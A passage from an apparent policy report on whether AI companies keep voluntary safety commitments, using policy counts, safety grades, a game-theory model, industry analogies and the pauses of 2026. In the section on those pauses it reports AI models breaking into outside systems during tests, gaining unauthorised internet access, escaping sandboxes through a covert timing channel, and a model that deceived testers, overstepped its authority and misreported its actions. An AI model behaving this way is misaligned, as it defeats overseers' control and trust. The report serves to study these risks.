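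METR first posted a list of company policies on 8 February 2025, just before the summit in France. It included policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By March, METR (2025) had added Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia, bringing the total to 12. xAI's policy was still marked as a draft, so the company had only partly met the deadline. Ten of the 16 original signatories and two of the four late joiners had published something that METR counted as a policy.

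METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted 12 policies in December, ten months after the deadline, although xAI's was no longer a draft. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

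The December count appears to be the latest complete one, so it is unclear exactly how many signatories had a policy in late 2026. A count from 2026 would also be weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Policies also change after publication, so an outsider checking a launch has to know which version applied that day. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026.

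Having a policy is only part of what the companies promised. METR's December comparison lists what each policy contains, including three elements that the Seoul text calls for.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
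| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six policies have all three elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR recorded whether each element was present, not how demanding it was. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, applied a stricter standard soon after the deadline. It found that most signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the Seoul promise.

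A company with a complete policy may still have promised little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score only 51 percent. That was almost three times the median, so companies could evidently do much better without inventing anything new. The study also found the policies too vague for outsiders to determine whether companies had kept their commitments.

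### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses companies more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Alibaba got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

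For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B- and Mistral an F. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers preparations for losing control of very advanced AI, and none got more than a D+. The reviewers also criticised four leading companies for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

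The index helps compare companies, but it is a poor measure of whether they keep their promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so their bad grades reflect what the reviewers think a responsible company should do. Grades can also change because a company discloses more. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reported that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

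The reviewers' own views matter too. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and two of its seven reviewers founded organisations that campaign on AI. The reviewers may well be right about the companies, but a panel that worried less about extinction would probably have given higher grades for existential safety.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It promoted the model as its most capable yet and let anyone use it for free, but published nothing about safety tests.

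Under the White House commitments, Google promised a report on every significant new public release that was more powerful than the existing frontier. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. Google also accepted a similar duty in a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, and at Seoul it promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models. But neither the White House nor the Seoul text set a deadline for providing this information after a launch.

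On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card (its name for a system card) because it considered the release experimental, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. By 9 April, Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about whether the British or American government institute had tested the model.

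Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that it had used some, but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the first card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

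The dispute returned on 29 August, when PauseAI, an activist group, published an open letter signed by 60 British lawmakers. They accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they asked the company to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
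- publish safety reports for future models on a set timeline;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". This answered the question from April about British testing, but Google did not say whether the testing came before the launch. Google reportedly confirmed to TIME that it had not given UK AISI the model before release.

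There is a strong case that Google's late report broke the spirit of its commitment, but a weaker case that it broke the wording, because Google did eventually publish the report and had never agreed to a date. Google's excuse that the release was experimental is not convincing, because the White House text covers public releases, and a model that anyone can use for free is public even if the company calls it experimental.

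The complaint about government testing has firmer support in the Seoul commitments. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved, but did not do so for five months, even when reporters asked. PauseAI made much the same distinction, accusing Google of violating the spirit of one Seoul commitment and explicitly violating another. Companies agreed in Seoul to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so the lack of early access for UK AISI is not a clear breach in itself.

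The wording of the commitments also left other companies room for interpretation that year. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That may have been right, since OpenAI had models that scored higher on many benchmarks, but OpenAI itself decided whether the model counted as frontier and therefore whether it had to publish a report.

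The dispute also shows that a one-off score can quickly go out of date. Wang and colleagues had given Google the point for reporting safety evaluations, based on its flagship model at the end of 2024. Less than three months later, Google launched its next flagship model without a report.

### Which promises do companies keep most often?

Companies most often keep promises they can meet by publishing something or joining a group, particularly if this also helps them commercially. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway, but only five published their safety evaluations. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the American testing institute, but Wang and colleagues could confirm for only seven that any such forum shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had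 evidently shared non-public information with the government as promised, through their 2024 testing agreements.

Companies seem more likely to keep a voluntary promise when it sets a clear task and a deadline. METR compared three safety policies in August 2024 and 12 in March 2025, just after the Seoul deadline. A few of the additional policies may have existed earlier, and some companies might have written one anyway, but the increase is among the better evidence that a voluntary promise changed what companies did. The White House commitments had no comparable deadline, so their effect is harder to separate from what the signatories already planned to do.

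A company's disclosure in one area is also a poor guide to its disclosure in another. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic study of what developers disclose. Yet IBM had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The index's average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of that fall may be due to new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not prove that the same companies became more secretive.

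None of these studies can show whether a company's staff follow its safety policy when a launch is at stake, or whether the promises have made any model safer. Companies' own claims are not enough to settle either question. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding people who found flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories report after six months on what they had done about each commitment, with evidence that outsiders can verify. Anthropic already publishes a page that lists its promises alongside its actions, which makes its claims easier to check, although the company is still assessing itself.

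## Why do some commitments hold while others are dropped?

A voluntary promise usually applies to every model a company trains or launches, so the company repeatedly has to decide whether the promise is worth keeping. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, call this a repeated game. A simple version shows when a company that cares only about its own payoff would keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

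### A promise as a repeated game

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model thoroughly before launch. Each year, it can keep the promise and earn c, or secretly break it and earn d, which is higher because the company saves money and launches sooner. Once outsiders discover a breach, customers, staff and officials stop trusting the company, and it earns p, which is lower than c, in every later year.

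The probability that outsiders detect a breach in a given period is q. The company values a payoff in the next period at δ (delta) times the same payoff now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. δ is close to 1 for a patient company that expects to be in business for decades, and much lower for one that could run out of money next year.

A company that always keeps its promise earns c now, δc in the next period, δ²c in the one after that, and so on. The total value of keeping the promise, K, is:

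K = c / (1 − δ)

A company that breaks its promise earns d now. With probability q, outsiders detect the breach and the company earns p from the next period on. With probability 1 − q, nobody notices and the company is back where it started. The value of breaking the promise, B, is therefore:

B = d + δ[qp / (1 − δ) + (1 − q)B]

Collecting the terms in B gives:

B = [d + δqp / (1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − q)]

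The promise holds if K is at least as large as B. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and by [1 − δ(1 − q)], which are both positive, turns this condition into:

c(1 − δ) + δqc ≥ d(1 − δ) + δqp

Rearranging gives:

δq(c − p) / (1 − δ) ≥ d − c

The right side is the extra profit from breaking the promise for one period. The left side is the expected loss that follows, which is c − p in every later period multiplied by the chance of detection. Solving for δ gives the lowest weight on the future at which the promise holds:

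δ ≥ (d − c) / [(d − c) + q(c − p)]

Some made-up payoffs show how the threshold moves. In each case below, keeping the promise pays 3 and exposure pays 1.

| Case | d | q | Calculation | Lowest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders detect every breach | 5 | 1 | 2 / (2 + 2) | 0.5 |
| Outsiders detect a breach one time in four | 5 | 0.25 | 2 / (2 + 0.5) | 0.8 |
| Outsiders detect every breach, but breaking the promise pays much more | 9 | 1 | 6 / (6 + 2) | 0.75 |

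A company with a δ of 0.6 would keep its promise in the first case and break it in the other two. Detection also achieves little if nobody reacts. If the payoff after exposure were 2.9 instead of 1, the threshold in the first case would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95, and only a very patient company would keep its promise.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It fixes the payoffs, whereas a real company earns less from keeping a promise once its rivals drop theirs, and the reward for breaking one grows with the market. It assumes everyone agrees on what counts as a breach, but Google and its critics disagreed about whether the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was one. It makes the punishment permanent, although customers often forgive a company or have nowhere better to go. It also treats the company as one person, when its researchers may care about a promise that its sales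 staff would willingly give up.

Perhaps the biggest omission is that a company can withdraw a promise openly. Outsiders then notice at once, so q is 1, but they may react mildly because the company has not deceived anyone. The company can then get much of the gain from a breach without the full penalty.

### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Older industries offer better evidence than AI does on whether promises work without penalties. The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe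 or lacking self-control.

Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose their own targets, so a company could in principle comply by saving office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

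In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced its members' toxic emissions. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with their estimate of what was normal for its size and type.

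Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than others in their part of the industry. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed characteristics of each company or facility. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme made members worse, and better evidence that it did not make them improve faster. Even the second conclusion has limits, because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study did not measure accidents or other matters the code covered.

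The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also protect a company that had an accident, since it could point out that it followed the accepted code. In *Policing Pollution*, a report on the same programme, Cunningham (1994) also found collective-action problems, because companies share the benefit of a good reputation but each would rather the others paid for it.

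The nuclear industry had more success. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over 100 interviews and other evidence. It described appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards, and identified INPO as a major cause of the improvement.

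His method can show how INPO put pressure on a badly run plant, but it cannot measure INPO's effect as precisely as King and Lenox measured emissions. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was also changing its approach after the accident, which must explain some of the improvement.

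Still, the two programmes differed in ways that fit the model. INPO could turn to the NRC, a regulator with legal power. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of an operator, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. A shutdown lowers p, the payoff after exposure, much more than embarrassment at a trade meeting does. According to the National Academies, the NRC also let INPO take the lead in setting training standards and accrediting operators' training programmes, then reviewed INPO's work. Chemical companies, by contrast, graded themselves, which kept q low.

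Competition probably mattered too. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and government regulation limited competition among them, so an operator gained less by skimping on safety. A study for the NRC examined the economic deregulation of American aviation, American railways and British nuclear power. It found that greater competition could be compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also raised productivity. But safety suffered in some respects in all three industries, partly because of financial pressure and job cuts.

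Nuclear operators also had a more direct interest in their rivals' safety than chemical companies did, because another serious accident could have threatened every plant in the country. Chemical companies mainly shared a reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without solving the underlying problem.

Comparing one programme from each industry cannot show how much each difference contributed. The best-supported explanation is the combination of outside checks and a credible penalty, since INPO had both and Responsible Care had neither. King later reached a similar view of self-regulation in general. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, sets out his argument that effective programmes need an outside threat, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

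By 2002 the chemical industry had added a mandatory security code with third-party verification to its programme, it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). But it had abolished the programme's public advisory panel in 2000, according to a former panel member writing in *Environmental Ethics*.

Frontier AI resembles each industry in some respects. As with nuclear power, there are few leading developers, and an accident at one damages trust in all of them. But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and no regulator has yet had both the NRC's expertise and its power to shut them down.

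### Pledges that companies dropped or rewrote

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by then, which would be a shrinking share of the total as the company grew, and it didn't require OpenAI to provide any particular amount in the first year.

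In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the fifth of computing power it was promised, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team without publishing a new version of the pledge. It said it was spreading the researchers across its other work to help meet its safety goals, which does not explain why the team had been denied computing power.

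OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team is the case that best fits the model's secret breach. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its computing power, so they learned of the problem only from former employees. The gain from breaking the promise was also large, because commercial teams could use any chips the safety team did not. OpenAI could still argue that it has until July 2027 to provide the rest of the computing power, but the team that was supposed to use it no longer exists.

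**Google's weapons pledge.** Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. They listed applications Google would not pursue, including "weapons or other technologies" whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed the whole list in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In the post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

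The old text was much easier to check. An outsider who learned that Google was building a targeting system could have said the company had broken its promise. Under the new text, Google could build the same system and argue it had overseen the work properly. The change was public, so Google did not deceive anyone. But Google made the 2018 pledge in large part because of pressure from staff, and by 2025 that pressure was evidently too weak to make the company keep it.

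Some companies have kept a promise but added an exception in case competitors don't match it. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, said in December 2023 that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". This barred OpenAI from launching a model that still posed a high risk with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version changed the categories and added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

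OpenAI attached conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning for allowing adjustments is that one company's restraint protects nobody if the same dangerous capability is already available elsewhere.

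That argument is sound for some dangers. If a rival's model already gives criminals a working method for an attack, blocking the same answer in ChatGPT achieves little. The argument is weaker for dangers that add up, such as agents that escape from tests, because a second careless company makes another accident more likely. Such clauses can also weaken everyone's promises at once. If several companies have them, one bad release could lead the whole industry to relax its rules, with each company deciding for itself whether the conditions had been met.

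In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. The policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI in a way that risked catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote, writing that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

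Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In the new text, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

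In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work. These should make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but they commit it to less. The 2023 policy required a pause if a model lacked adequate safeguards, whereas under the 2026 policy a pause depends partly on how Anthropic judges its position relative to competitors.

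Kaplan's argument has some force, since a pause by one company would probably hurt that company badly and might delay dangerous AI very little. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what they did. The exception for rivals was first an emergency clause, then a footnote, and eventually replaced the rule. In the model's terms, the gain from going ahead was far larger than in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller business.

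A company can also publish new principles without saying which old ones they replace. In April 2026, Altman published a new set for OpenAI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) compares them with the company's 2018 charter and finds them more political and less focused on a future AGI.

### The pauses and the shelved release of 2026

Despite these rewritten pledges, AI companies do sometimes make serious sacrifices for safety. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or cancelled valuable work.

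| What the company held back | What came just before | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face in July | The first pause lasted two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins by its models during tests | Anthropic reported in August that it had paused the training environments for several weeks |
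| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Training restarted on 1 October, without live internet access |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Cancelled in September, with no new date announced at the time |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to the company | Postponed from November to January, and possibly longer |

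**OpenAI in August.** The models that attacked Hugging Face also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

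OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. The company said the changes to its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

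OpenAI's earlier promise in its Preparedness Framework explains part of this. The framework requires strong safeguards during development, not just at launch, for a model with critical capabilities. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have such capabilities in cybersecurity and applied its strictest rules to the model. A significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to meet those rules on 18 August.

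But OpenAI first halted work in July, immediately after the attack and before it reached that conclusion about Astra. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and that it needed to go beyond the existing framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework while the largest run was on hold. So the attack better explains the August pause, and the framework mainly helped determine which models faced the toughest restrictions.

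Anthropic's pause in August had a similar cause. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and one had made unauthorised attempts on real people's projects in a UK AISI exercise. The company stopped the kind of work in which these failures had happened. The February policy no longer contained a general duty to pause, so this decision is hard to attribute to a prior promise. Anthropic would also have had great difficulty defending itself if it had continued the same tests and another break-in had followed.

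When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it said it was ready to slow down again if it could not ensure enough control and safety, as reported in Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI acted on its statement by stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

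The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In another experiment, agents in separate environments with no network connection between them passed information to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

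OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed training on 1 October. Its frontier models now train offline on stored copies of web pages, which The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes as OpenAI's answer to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The September pause thus led to a lasting change in how the company trains its models. The new incident was plainly the immediate cause of the pause. OpenAI's recent statement may have made it harder to carry on as usual, but the company had also just learned that its August repairs were not enough.

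OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to need less human help than GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, shortly before its annual developer conference, that it had dropped the release.

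Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less likely to avoid work. But it fell short in staying within its authority and in telling users what it had done, Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported. OpenAI is not known to have published a numerical limit for either problem beforehand, so outsiders cannot check whether it followed a fixed rule or made a judgement under pressure.

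No outside attack forced this decision, so it is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a launch. But the decision also partly suited OpenAI's commercial interests. Customers would not want to delegate long tasks to a model that exceeded its authority and misreported its work, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell them. As in the industries studied for the NRC, safety is easier to choose when it also improves the product. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI must also have known that a launch followed by another scandal could do it far more harm than missing an October release.

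On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable.

Amodei emphasised that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic wanted higher standards of security and alignment than it could meet in November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed more than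 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal.

The announcement also covered releases, though accounts differ. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Standard mentioned only the delay in training and the 14-day wait. The company continued smaller research projects, so it did not stop all work that could make its models more capable.

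Fear of an immediate repeat is a weaker explanation for this decision. The decision fits Amodei's September call to pace AI development and came nine months after Anthropic gave up its formal duty to pause. The company apparently still wanted to slow down in some circumstances but no longer wanted to commit to doing so in advance.

How much Anthropic stood to lose by pausing helps explain the difference. Under the 2023 policy, a pause could have lasted as long as the safety problem did, perhaps years, while rivals trained better models. In November Anthropic chose the length itself, kept some research going and could set a date for resuming. The extra profit from breaking a promise, d − c in the model, is much smaller when keeping it means pausing for six weeks than when it could mean losing the company's place in the market.

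Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the decision. Anthropic's share price rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company sold shares to the public, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Other news may have contributed to the rise. The same article cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that slower development could benefit the companies because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. If he is right, the delay is less of a sacrifice than it appears, though Amodei described the setbacks to Anthropic's launches as "costly delays".

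### Incidents, law and public pressure

Recent incidents best explain when three of the five acts of restraint happened. OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's pause in August each followed a failure in the company's own systems, and each restricted the kind of work that had failed. Of the other two, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and Anthropic acted in November without a triggering event. However, both decisions came after months in which each company had seen its models act without authorisation.

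Legal exposure probably contributed, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. California's Senate Bill 53 already required large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so ignoring one was riskier than when companies wrote the first ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers directly to frontier safety laws, and OpenAI also had to answer to two attorneys general under its 2025 restructuring. However, no known law or court order required any of the five pauses, and California sued OpenAI only in November, after its pauses had ended. Companies have a reason not to mention legal fears in a blog post, so the absence of such fears from the public explanations proves little.

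Public pressure is hard to separate from the incidents, because the attack on Hugging Face created much of it. This pressure seems most important for the November announcement. Amodei announced the delay in an essay in which he asked Congress for binding rules, and Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for limits on superintelligence a few hours later. Grande (2026) noted that the leaders of both companies pointed to their recent voluntary pauses when asking for tighter controls. An announced pause can therefore help a company persuade lawmakers and the public that it is sincere, which a quiet delay would not do.

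Prior promises seem to have mattered least for the timing of these decisions. They may have mattered more inside the companies, where a written threshold gives worried employees something to cite and managers a procedure to follow in a crisis. The treatment of Astra in August is the clearest example. The effect of promises would be easier to judge if a company had stopped because of a promise alone, when nothing had recently gone wrong and few people were watching.

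Competition remains the main threat to longer pauses. Business Standard reported that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also reported that on 30 November OpenAI asked for common standards, so that companies that take time to secure their systems do not lose out to faster rivals. The companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because competition authorities might treat such an agreement as a cartel. Chemical companies had a related problem, since antitrust rules often limit how far members of a trade association may punish one another.

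Anthropic may soon face this pressure. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security progress by January. According to UA.News, the financial effects of a longer delay might appear in the second half of 2027, when customers would expect a new model and competitors might already have one.

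## Do informal arrangements lead to law or take its place?

When Anthropic and OpenAI publicised their voluntary pauses in late 2026, they also asked for binding rules. Voluntary practice can make such rules easier to write, because legislators can copy wording companies have already tried and point out that compliance is possible. It can also lead legislators to think they don't need to act. There is evidence of both effects in AI policy since 2023.

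### How self-regulation can head off a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the second effect in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), using pollution as their example. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, the companies and the public compete to influence what the law requires.

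A simplified version shows why companies might act first. Suppose the law would be worth L to the public, the campaign would cost F, and the companies' voluntary measures are worth V. The public gains from campaigning only if:

L − F > V

Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by offering voluntary measures worth L − F. If L is 10 and F is 4, they need to offer only 6. If a scandal has already brought people together and reduced F to 1, the companies have to offer 9.

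This need not harm the public, which ends up at least as well off as if it had paid for a campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which both sides benefit. They also found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The finding suggests that the threat of regulation makes companies act, but not that their actions prevented any particular law.

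The theory fits AI less well because a factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, whereas an AI company can withdraw a pledge once legislators have lost interest. The public would then have given up its campaign in exchange for measures that lasted only a year or two.

### From company policy to statute

The frontier safety policy is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law, and its terms changed at each step.

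| Text | What it asks of a developer | Whom it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, from 2023 | Whatever the company chooses to promise | The company itself | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a policy with risk thresholds, and stop if it can't stay below them | 16 signatories, later 20 | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Adopt and follow a safety framework, and give it to the EU's AI Office | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | None in the code, but the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
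| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Write, publish and comply with a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Similar large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

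The EU's code is partly voluntary. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code describes one way to do so. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both.

SB 53 drew directly on company practice. According to its findings, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The voluntary frameworks had shown that companies could write such documents, and the inconsistent reporting gave legislators a reason to require them. The law made the frameworks an enforceable duty, required developers to report on new models and serious incidents, and added protection for whistleblowers.

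The change in wording matters as much as the penalties. The EU code keeps a version of the Seoul promise to stop, since signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable under their own criteria. SB 53 contains no general duty to stop. It requires a company to follow its own framework, so a promise to pause becomes enforceable only if the framework includes one.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. There is no public evidence that the law caused this, but any company's lawyers would now prefer a vague framework to a precise one.

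New York's law also became weaker before it was final. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban and cut the penalties by 90 percent. Developers must still report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

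### Outside audits

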